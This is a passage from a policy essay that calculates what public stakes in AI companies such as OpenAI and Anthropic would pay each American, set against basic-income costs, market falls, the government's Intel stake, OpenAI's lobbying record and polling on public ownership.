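OpenAI's March valuation of about $850 billion is out of date. In November the company raised $11 billion at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, according to Deutscher's *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation* (2026). Based on the figures in ABC News' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026), Anthropic was valued at about $1.5 trillion when it went public on 19 November at $83 a share, and SpaceX, which now includes xAI, was worth about $1.95 trillion that day.

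Sanders uses the widest definition of the industry. If half of the companies his bill covers is worth $7 trillion, all of them are worth $14 trillion. The table assumes a 4 per cent payout and 340 million recipients, roughly the whole population, including children.

| What the fund owns | Fund value | Value per person | Payment per person per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% of OpenAI at $850 billion | $42.5 billion | $125 | $5 |
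| 5% of OpenAI at $1.25 trillion | $62.5 billion | $184 | $7 |
| 5% of OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX | $235 billion | $690 | $28 |
| 5% of all companies under the Sanders bill | $700 billion | $2,060 | $82 |
| 50% of all companies under the Sanders bill | $7 trillion | $20,600 | $820 |

The government could sell the OpenAI stake and give everyone $184 once, or keep it and pay everyone $7 a year. But the government may never receive the stake. Cameron (2026), in *Silicon Valley Socialism*, a critical essay on public stakes in AI companies, cites a Washington Sun report alleging that Altman privately denied planning to give the government 5 per cent.

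The valuations are also less certain than they look, because the investors who set OpenAI's price in November bought less than 1 per cent of the company, and nobody knows what the rest would sell for. According to Ehsan's *OpenAI Just Raised $11 Billion at a $1.25 Trillion Valuation* (2026), OpenAI had first sought a valuation of $1.4 trillion. At that valuation, the stake would have been worth $206 a person. Nolan's *Should Americans get an equity stake in AI?* (2026) reports that some in the industry expected a donation of between 1 and 5 per cent. A 1 per cent stake in OpenAI would pay each person about $1.50 a year.

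Sanders promises more than the $820 in the table because he assumes a higher payout rate. Newsday reports that his payments of more than $1,000 are based on a yearly payout of 5 per cent, which Columbia Gorge News calculates as $1,045 a person. With 340 million recipients, each would receive $1,030. His figure is therefore right if the fund is worth $7 trillion and none of the payout goes to public services.

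Alaska's fund holds about $141,000 per recipient, nearly seven times as much as Sanders's would. But its regular dividend is $1,000, because most of the money withdrawn each year goes to public services.

### What a basic income would cost

The United States has about 265 million adults. Paying each of them $1,000 a month would cost $3.2 trillion a year, or about a tenth of GDP. The federal government collected about $5.2 trillion in revenue in the 2025 fiscal year, so the programme would use about 60 per cent of it.

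A fund with a 4 per cent payout rate would need $80 trillion to pay the same amount. That is roughly the value of all companies listed on American stock exchanges, and more than two-fifths of American households' total wealth of about $180 trillion, including homes and pensions.

The $3.2 trillion figure overstates how much a UBI would burden taxpayers. Someone who receives $12,000 and pays $12,000 more in tax is no worse off, although both sums appear in the budget. If the government recovered the whole payment from the better-off half of adults, it would have to redistribute only about $1.6 trillion. A legislature could also replace some existing benefits with the payment. Even so, the tax increase would be one of the largest in American history.

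The government could in theory borrow the money to buy shares, but ten-year government bonds yielded 5.02 per cent on 4 December 2026, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink as AI sell-off deepens on OpenAI revenue worries* (2026). At that rate, interest on $80 trillion would cost $4 trillion a year, more than the $3.2 trillion the fund would pay out. Borrowing and buying on that scale would also drive up interest rates and share prices.

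### Growth

Sanders told Gizmodo that the $1,000 payment "will probably go up". Whether it does depends on how fast share prices rise. If the fund has to sell 5 per cent of its shares each year, the remaining shares must rise in price by about 5.3 per cent a year after inflation to keep the payment steady.

The next table starts with the $7 trillion fund and a 4 per cent payout, and assumes that the fund raises all its cash by selling shares.

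| Share price growth per year, after inflation | Fund after ten years | Payment per person per year |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | $4.7 trillion | $550 |
| 5% | $7.6 trillion | $890 |
| 10% | $12.1 trillion | $1,420 |
| 20% | $28.8 trillion | $3,390 |

Growth of 20 per cent a year for ten years would multiply the share price by about six, which would be extraordinary for a whole industry already worth $14 trillion. Every adult and child would then receive $280 a month, a useful amount but not enough for a family to live on. With a 5 per cent stake, the same growth would bring each person's payment to about $340 a year.

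### New shares

Because of dilution, the public's stake would not grow as fast as OpenAI's valuation. In February 2026, OpenAI announced $110 billion of new investment at a valuation of $730 billion before the money arrived, as it reported in *Scaling AI for everyone* (2026). Suppose the public had held 5 per cent just before that:

1. Its stake was worth $36.5 billion.
2. The new money raised the company's value to $840 billion.
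3. The stake was still worth $36.5 billion, which was now 4.35 per cent of the company.
4. At November's valuation of $1.25 trillion, it would have been worth at most $54 billion, rather than the $62.5 billion that 5 per cent would suggest.

That is $160 a person instead of $184. The public would not have lost anything in February, because the new investors paid a fair price and the company held their cash. Shares that a company gives employees as pay are more likely to cost the public money, because they bring in no cash, though they may save the company some wages.

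### Companies that pay no dividends

The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, shows how little cash a large stake can produce. At the end of 2025 it held shares and rights to shares worth about $167 billion, and it gave about $41 million in grants that year, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026). At the same payout rate of 0.025 per cent, the public's 5 per cent of OpenAI would pay each American less than 5 cents a year. The foundation can sell shares to give away more, but so far it has given away little relative to its wealth.

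Singh reports in *Is Anthropic Worth $1 Trillion—or $1.3 Trillion?* that Anthropic went to the stock market with nearly $901 billion of infrastructure commitments, which leave little room for dividends. Cameron calculates that the 5 per cent Sanders promised is about ten times the usual cash yield of technology shares. He argues that forcing companies to pay it would slow the growth that the public stake is supposed to capture.

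Sanders's fund would therefore have to sell around $350 billion of shares every year, more than four times the roughly $81 billion raised by Anthropic's initial public offering, the largest in history. Spread over 250 trading days, that comes to $1.4 billion a day. Investors trade far more than that in the biggest listed technology companies, but shares in private companies would be much harder to sell.

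Relying on sales also makes the payments depend on how other investors value the shares. Cameron argues that the fund would be worth less than $7 trillion once the government had taken half of each company with the stated aim of being able to slow it down. If share prices fell by 30 per cent as a result, the yearly payment at Sanders's payout rate would be $720 instead of $1,030. Lower share prices would not reduce payments funded by dividends as long as profits held up.

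### Falling markets

*Nvidia shares plunge as Anthropic can't stop the AI selloff* (Bomey, 2026) reports that Nvidia, which makes most of the chips used for AI, lost 47.5 per cent of its value, or more than $2.5 trillion, between 6 October and 20 November 2026. In those weeks the technology-heavy Nasdaq index fell by 17.9 per cent and the broader S&P 500 by 11.6 per cent. Here is what falls of the same size would do to a $7 trillion fund.

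| The fund falls as much as | Fund value | Payment per person per year at 4% |
|---|---|---|
| No fall | $7.0 trillion | $820 |
| The S&P 500 | $6.2 trillion | $730 |
| The Nasdaq | $5.7 trillion | $680 |
| Nvidia | $3.7 trillion | $430 |

A fund of AI companies would probably have fallen by more than the Nasdaq and less than Nvidia. A fund that bought a wide range of businesses, as OpenAI's policy paper recommends, would have done better, but it would have gained less if AI companies had risen sharply.

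Anthropic's first week on the stock market was even worse. Its shares opened at $111.50, valuing the company at $2.01 trillion, and had fallen below the $83 offer price by the fourth trading day, according to Duprey (2026) in *Anthropic Just Wiped Out Nearly $500 Billion in Market Value*. A 5 per cent public stake would have been worth $296 a person at the opening price and less than $220 by the fourth day.

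Much of the sell-off had little to do with how many jobs AI was replacing. Bomey blames falling confidence in AI spending, tighter credit and a scandal involving Nvidia's chief executive. On 4 December Nvidia fell another 7.8 per cent after a report that it would file its quarterly accounts late, and other AI shares dropped on news that OpenAI's revenue was behind its internal targets (The Straits Times' *Wall Street records sharp drop as Nvidia sparks fresh AI worries* (2026)). This weakens the case for AI shares as insurance, because the translator in the earlier example could lose half of a dividend over an accounting delay at Nvidia while losing just as much work to chatbots as before.

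A fund can soften such falls by basing its payout on its average value over several years, as Alaska does. Suppose a fund is worth 100 for four years and then falls to 52.5, as Nvidia did. The five-year average is 90.5, so the payment falls by less than a tenth, but the fund is now paying out 6.9 per cent of its current value. This does no harm if prices recover, but if they don't, the payment keeps falling for four more years, and the fund has meanwhile sold more of its shares at low prices.

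### How large would AI companies have to become?

By the same formula, paying 265 million adults $1,000 a month at a 4 per cent payout would require the public to own $80 trillion of assets. If the public held a 5 per cent stake in the companies, they would have to be worth 20 times that, or about $1,600 trillion.

| Public stake in AI companies | Value the companies would need | Multiple of today's $14 trillion |
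|---|---|---|
| 5% | $1,590 trillion | 114 |
| 10% | $795 trillion | 57 |
| 25% | $318 trillion | 23 |
| 50% | $159 trillion | 11 |
| 100% | $80 trillion | 6 |

A value of $1,590 trillion is about 20 times that of today's American stock market and roughly three times the world's private wealth. To pay shareholders 4 per cent of it each year, the companies would need annual profits of at least $64 trillion, about twice American GDP. AI might one day make the world economy large enough for that, but $1,000 a month would then be a tiny part of average income, and Altman's complaint about fixed payments would apply to it.

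A 50 per cent stake is a more serious possibility. For families to get the full payment, the companies would have to become 11 times as valuable, which would take about 13 years at 20 per cent growth a year after inflation. Until then, the fund could not sell any shares to send out cheques, so families would receive almost nothing for more than a decade.

The bottom row of the table shows that if the public owned every AI company outright today, a 4 per cent payout would give each adult about $176 a month. How generous the companies are therefore matters less than it seems, because AI companies are still too small a part of the economy to support everyone. Altman's 2021 plan reached $13,500 a year only because it covered nearly all companies and land and collected 2.5 per cent of their value every year. Applied to AI companies alone, the same 2.5 per cent would raise $350 billion, or about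 $1,030 a person. Sanders's fund would pay the same amount, because it would pay out 5 per cent of a half stake, which equals 2.5 per cent of the companies' total value.

Ownership could start to replace a monthly basic income if it covered as much of the economy as Meade proposed. He wanted the state to own about half of the nation's capital. Half of American household wealth is $90 trillion, and paying out 4 per cent of that each year would give each adult about $1,130 a month. Neither OpenAI nor Sanders has suggested anything near that scale.

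A government could also build the fund slowly. If it set aside $1 trillion a year, nearly a fifth of federal revenue, and earned 4 per cent after inflation, it would have $80 trillion after about 37 years. The fund could then pay every adult $1,000 a month without further taxes. If the government paid out the $1 trillion each year instead of saving it, every adult could receive $314 a month from the first year.

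## Would a public stake serve the public or the companies?

A stake on the terms OpenAI has discussed would probably do more for OpenAI than for the public. The company would gain goodwill when AI is unpopular, and each American would get a few dollars a year, perhaps without voting rights. A larger stake with voting rights could serve the public well, even if the companies proposed it for selfish reasons. But it would also give the government a stronger motive to protect companies it is supposed to regulate.

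### A cheap gift before a listing

Critics suspect OpenAI of trying to win goodwill before it sells shares on the stock market. Salvaggio (2026) noted in *OpenAI’s New ‘Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age’ is a Policymercial* that the company released its April policy paper under "the pressures of an impending IPO". The Irish Times' *OpenAI proposes handing Trump administration 5% stake* (2026) likewise linked the July talks to rising political pressure.

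The gift could easily pay for itself. If OpenAI gave away 5 per cent of its shares, the other shareholders would break even once the goodwill raised the company's value by about 5.3 per cent. They would also break even if the gift reduced the chance of a law like Sanders's, which would take half the company, by 10 percentage points.

In Altman's defence, he proposed shared equity in 2017 and 2021, when OpenAI had much less to fear from voters. According to Ma, he also pitched a public stake to Trump in early 2025, more than a year before Sanders published his bill, so he did not invent the idea to fend off Sanders. But his record doesn't explain why his company now offers a single donation instead of the yearly tax he once wanted.

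### Would a part-owner regulate gently?

A government that owns part of a company loses money when its rules make the company less valuable. *OpenAI Discusses Giving US Government 5% Stake, Report Says* (Abdullahi, 2026) raised this conflict as soon as the talks became public. *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?* (Zuckerman, 2026) suggested that AI companies may want a public fund as insurance against regulation, Chinese competition and their own struggle to make a profit.

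The size of the conflict depends on the size of the stake. The federal government already has a financial interest in every profitable company because it taxes profits at 21 per cent, which leaves shareholders $79 of every $100. A 5 per cent stake would raise the government's share of that $100 from $21 to about $25, and a 50 per cent stake would raise it to $60.50.

OpenAI's offer would therefore add little to the government's financial reasons for leniency. Sanders's plan is much tougher on the companies but would create a far bigger conflict of interest. If a new safety rule cut the value of AI companies by a tenth, his fund would lose $700 billion. The yearly payment of about $1,030 a person would fall by about $100, and voters would complain to politicians.

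Politicians may also care about a share price for reasons that have little to do with revenue. A president can boast about a rising stake more easily than about corporate tax receipts. Keeping the shares away from the officials who oversee the companies would help. The Commerce Department, which holds the government's shares in Intel, also houses the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests AI models. If the department held shares in OpenAI too, one cabinet secretary would be responsible for both the investment and the tests.

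Public ownership matters less when a government decides whether to rescue a company. The US government owned no shares in General Motors until it bailed the carmaker out in 2009, and it later lost roughly $10 billion on the shares it received (Liedtke, 2025, *Trump in talks for government to take 10% stake in Intel*). Politicians acted because of the number of jobs at risk. A large AI company that owed enough money to enough lenders might also be rescued whoever owned it, though millions of voters waiting for a dividend would add to the pressure. Altman has said he doesn't want such help. In November 2025, after OpenAI's finance chief had suggested a federal "backstop" for its spending on chips, he wrote that the company did not want government guarantees for its data centres.

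### Does OpenAI lobby for what it proposes?

Critics also charge that OpenAI offers a stake in place of taxes and binding rules. Weeks argues that technology leaders float such ideas as alternatives to taxing their companies, and quotes Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, a Democratic congresswoman, as "skeptical about their willingness to pay". In *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence is so big*, Goldman (2026) reports that Anton Leicht, a visiting scholar at the Carnegie Endowment, called OpenAI's April paper "comms work to provide cover for regulatory nihilism". He meant that the paper's ideas were too ambitious and vague for anyone to enact, and that meanwhile there would be no regulation.

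OpenAI's written proposals contradict the charge. Its document calls for higher taxes on capital as well as a public fund, and it recommends audits of AI systems and reports on dangerous incidents. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, a group that campaigns for AI safety laws and has clashed with OpenAI, told Goldman that some of these were good ideas.

OpenAI's conduct supports the charge more strongly. Salvaggio and Goldman describe several cases in which the company or its leaders worked against measures similar to those in the paper.

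| Subject | OpenAI's paper, April 2026 | What OpenAI or its leaders did |
|---|---|---|
| Audits and incident reports | Recommends both | Opposed SB 1047, a California bill of 2024 that required both, and lobbied the governor to veto it, which he did |
| Access to computing | Proposes a "Right to AI" | Opposed the same bill, which would have set up a public computing cluster |
| Safeguards for advanced AI | Wants government and industry to develop them | OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, became the biggest donor to Leading the Future, a political group that attacked Alex Bores, the main sponsor of New York's AI safety law |

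OpenAI also lobbied to weaken parts of the European Union's AI Act, according to Salvaggio. Calvin accuses the company of using intimidation to undermine SB 53, a later California transparency law, and of using its lawsuit with Elon Musk as a pretext to target critics. Calvin's organisation was one of those critics, so he is not neutral either.

Most of this happened before OpenAI wrote its paper, and a company can change its position. The clearest recent example is the campaign against Bores, who ran for Congress in 2026, but the money came from Brockman rather than OpenAI. Chris Lehane, whose global affairs team at OpenAI wrote the paper, is also thought to be a force behind the group. Salvaggio's sympathetic explanation for the opposition to SB 1047 is that OpenAI may have objected to states regulating AI, or to the bill's details, rather than to its aims.

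OpenAI's lobbying supports that explanation, though it doesn't help the company much. In March 2025 the company asked the White House to protect AI developers from differing state laws, and proposed that developers work voluntarily with the federal government in return. With a donated stake, OpenAI would again be offering something voluntary while state legislators were trying to pass something binding.

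OpenAI's sincerity about taxes is harder to judge. The economist Joseph Stiglitz, whom Weeks quotes, argues that technology leaders are pushing for smaller government while publishing plans that only a strong government could carry out. Leicht suggested that the industry put its political money and lobbying skill behind the paper's agenda. If OpenAI spent as much promoting a specific capital gains tax as Brockman has spent on Leading the Future, few people would still call the paper a cover.

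Altman's rival Amodei has been more willing to say that taxation is the answer. He told Axios in January that "we have enormous wealth, but distribution is a problem", and warned that a badly designed response would bring out a mob. Weeks points out that Amodei didn't propose a specific tax at the time.

### Depending on a few companies

Salvaggio objects that OpenAI's fund would "enroll every citizen in a generative AI mutual fund". People whose income depended on AI companies might vote against anything that threatened those companies, including rules they would otherwise support.

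Nobody would depend on OpenAI for $7 a year, but many poor households would for $1,000 or more, and at that level the objection becomes serious. People with savings, however, are already in this position. According to Zuckerman, seven technology companies that have invested heavily in AI make up about a third of the value of the S&P 500, up from just over a fifth in 2022. Someone with $90,000 in a retirement fund that tracks the index has about $30,000 in those companies. A public fund would give people without savings the same exposure and the same reason to want AI companies to do well.

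A fund can avoid much of this by buying other assets. Norway's oil fund started with money from one industry and invested it in thousands of companies around the world. It now holds more than $390,000 for each Norwegian, and a fall in the oil price does it little harm. Parliament sets its mandate, the fund publishes every shareholding, and its ethical rules exclude companies that make tobacco or nuclear weapons.

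Spreading the money, however, limits a fund's influence. Norway's fund owns about 1.5 per cent of the average listed company, too little to change how any of them behaves. To influence AI, a public fund would need large holdings in a few AI companies, and citizens would then depend on those companies.

### What has the Intel stake changed?

The American government has owned part of the chipmaker Intel since August 2025, which gives some evidence about how public stakes work in practice. It agreed to buy 433.3 million shares, or 9.9 per cent of the company, at $20.47 each. Intel said the government would be a passive owner, with no board seat or right to inside information, and would vote with the board on most matters. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had promised days earlier that the administration would not meddle in the business.

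The government paid for its $8.9 billion stake in Intel with grants that the company had already won but not yet received. It also gave up its rights to share in the profits from an earlier $2.2 billion grant and to claw the money back. The stake therefore replaced other public claims on Intel, and OpenAI's critics fear that a stake would replace taxes and rules in the same way.

The investment has been profitable but unpredictable. Phillips (2026), in *The Government's $37 Billion Intel Round Trip Is a Warning*, calculates that the government's Intel shares were worth about $61 billion on 22 June 2026 and about $24 billion in early November. By the end of November they were worth close to $25 billion, still nearly three times what the government paid. The $16 billion gain comes to about $47 for each American. Scott Lincicome (2026) of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argues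 in *The Government's Intel Bet Was Even Worse Than Expected* that the stake has grown into a large and risky portfolio.

The government has no information rights as an owner, but officials have been much more involved than the agreement suggests. Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, goes to Washington about once a month to meet them and regularly briefs Lutnick by phone on customers and progress. The finance chief reports to a senior Commerce official every quarter. These details come from a Wall Street Journal investigation summarised in Chinese by 龙 in *强力施压苹果、英伟达，为了扶持英特尔，白宫“手段尽出*.

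The administration has also helped Intel find customers. In the summer of 2025, while Apple was negotiating an exemption from a planned 100 per cent tariff on imported chips, Trump and Lutnick urged its chief executive, Tim Cook, to have Intel make some of the company's chips, according to MacRumors' *Apple Agreed to Intel Chips Amid White House Tariff Talks* (2026). Apple got its exemption after it pledged to invest hundreds of billions of dollars in the United States. Almost a year later Trump announced in a post that Apple would use Intel's factories, and Intel's shares rose to a record. He also pointed out in the post that the government's stake was now worth $60 billion, according to CBS News' *Intel shares leap after Trump says it's working with Apple*.

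The stake may not be responsible for all of this. The pressure on Apple began at about the same time as the share purchase, and the administration wanted more chips made in America anyway. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said the White House had nothing to do with his company's $5 billion investment in Intel. The clearest benefit was financial. Intel's executives say they would have had to cut investment sharply without the money from the government, Nvidia and the Japanese investor SoftBank. Even so, the part of Intel that makes chips for other companies lost $10.4 billion over four quarters.

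Court papers from a shareholder's lawsuit suggest that Intel had little choice about giving the government a stake. TechSpot's *Intel was told the government's 10% stake wasn't up for negotiation* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department's lawyer admitted the board could refuse. But according to a summary prepared for the directors, he said refusal "will have consequences" he couldn't predict. He also invited the directors to consider the value of a friend in the administration, including when they dealt with customers. The board found the terms unattractive but accepted them within days. Intel's lawyers say the company negotiated and won better terms. The Justice Department argues that the law on semiconductor subsidies allows the deal.

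OpenAI has suggested that other AI companies give similar stakes. Judging by that episode, the gifts might be less voluntary for a rival that received a phone call from the Commerce Department than for OpenAI, which proposed them. The lawyer's remark about a friend in the administration is also the best evidence that a public stake can win a company favours, because an official used them as a selling point.

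In September 2025 the Kent Clark Center's *Government as Owner* asked a panel of financial economists whether government ownership of stakes in American companies is "measurably detrimental to corporate performance". Weighted by how confident they were, 67 per cent agreed. More than 80 per cent agreed that it is "substantially detrimental to good corporate governance". But Jonathan Parker of MIT thought that small holdings without votes did little damage and worked much like a tax on dividends. By that reasoning, OpenAI's offer would be fairly harmless if the shares carried no votes, but the public would then have no say in the company.

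### Who would be in control?

Many critics of OpenAI fear that a public stake would make the government serve the companies. David Sacks, Trump's former adviser on AI, fears the reverse. He argued in June that public ownership would speed up a "corporate-government fusion" that had already begun. According to Ma, Sacks wrote that a government in control of AI could watch its citizens, enforce political conformity, and make benefits conditional on approved behaviour. He expected conservatives to be the targets.

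This objection is much stronger against the Sanders bill than against OpenAI's offer. A bipartisan commission would cast half of the votes in every large AI company, and any president would be tempted to control it. But a government can pressure a company without owning shares, as Apple found when it asked for a tariff exemption, so keeping the state from becoming an owner would remove only part of the danger Sacks describes.

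Elizabeth Wilkins and Todd Tucker, of the progressive Roosevelt Institute, think public ownership could make AI companies more accountable. In *How Public Equity Can Promote a Revived American Democracy* (2026), they argue that a handful of companies are remaking workplaces and public debate, and that the public needs a real say in how they do it. They criticise how Trump acquired his stakes, with almost no public discussion, rather than the stakes themselves. They also point out that public bodies own all or part of well-known European companies, including Volkswagen and Renault, and credit this with limiting the movement of jobs abroad.

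A minority owner can have real power. At Volkswagen, the German state of Lower Saxony holds about 20 per cent of the votes and can block the most important decisions, which need more than 80 per cent. Lawmakers could give an American fund a similar veto over a few decisions, such as whether to release a model that has failed a safety test. The fund wouldn't need to own half of the company, and Sacks would have less to fear from a veto than from a general power to run the company.

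But Congress could also give a regulator the power to stop such a release, without the public owning any shares. The rule would cover every developer, including any that had not given the public a stake. Ownership adds most for decisions that are hard to write rules for in advance, such as how quickly to replace workers. A public director might influence these decisions if the director answered to the public and not just to the president.

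### What the public thinks

In an AP-NORC poll published in October 2026, 64 per cent of Americans said AI was developing too fast, 27 per cent said the speed was about right and 8 per cent said it was too slow (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*). About eight in ten called it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and nearly as many wanted it to protect workers. In a September poll of voters, half thought AI was moving too fast (Gold, 2026, *The public wants a say in AI development*).

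Public stakes appear to be popular. In a July survey, 69 per cent supported forcing AI companies to give 50 per cent of their stock to a public wealth fund, according to *69% of Americans back public ownership of big AI firms* (Stanciuc, 2026). Reports differ on who was surveyed. *Americans back sharing AI wealth as debate over industry’s economic benefits grows* (Diamant, 2026) also describes the respondents as Americans in general, but *More and more US employees back forcing AI companies to transfer half* (Cawley, 2026) describes them as employees. A survey of employees would leave out retired people and anyone without a job. People may also answer differently once they hear that the government would vote the shares, or that their own pension funds would lose part of their holdings.

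That last point could matter a lot, because Americans don't trust the people who would be in charge. In the AP-NORC poll, 67 per cent disapproved of Trump's handling of AI, and Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) reported little confidence in either party. Many people seem to want the public to own AI companies but don't much like any government that might hold the shares, so accounts in their own names might suit them better.

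Polls on basic income are less favourable, but they are older and used different questions. When the Pew Research Center asked Americans in 2020 about a federal payment of $1,000 a month to every adult citizen, 45 per cent were in favour and 54 per cent against. In an August 2025 poll by Abacus Data that Weeks cites, 32 per cent of Canadians picked a basic income guarantee as the most effective way to soften AI's effect on jobs. Support for the policy may be higher than that, since respondents could pick only one answer. Altman's change of view may well match public opinion, but a fair test would be to have the same people choose between a cheque and a stake of equal value.

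The July survey was about a compulsory transfer ten times the size of the largest donation OpenAI has discussed, so its results are not an endorsement of OpenAI's plan. If anything, they show why the company might want to settle the matter early.

### Motive and merit

OpenAI's motives are probably mixed, and nobody can measure how much each one matters. Lucia Velasco, an economist at the Inter-American Development Bank, told Goldman that OpenAI was "the most interested party" in the debate. She said this was no reason to dismiss its paper, but that it made it important to ensure OpenAI did not also decide the outcome of the debate it had started.

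If OpenAI handed over 5 per cent of its shares and the government gave up nothing in return, Americans would be slightly better off, even if Altman's motives were selfish.

A company's motive is most useful for predicting which terms it will resist. OpenAI has the least to lose from a single donation of shares without voting rights, and more to lose from voting rights, protection against dilution, or a duty to contribute every year. Those terms would also make the stake worth more to the public, so the government would have to insist on them.

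OpenAI's record on past promises is another reason to put the terms in law. The company once promised a fifth of its computing power to a team working on the safety of very advanced AI. Salvaggio writes that the team received only 1 to 2 per cent, on ageing hardware, before Altman oversaw its closure.

The government should also consider any tax it might give up by accepting the gift. The tax Altman proposed in 2021 would collect about 5 per cent of OpenAI in two years, so the public would be better off refusing the gift if accepting it delayed a tax like that by more than two years.
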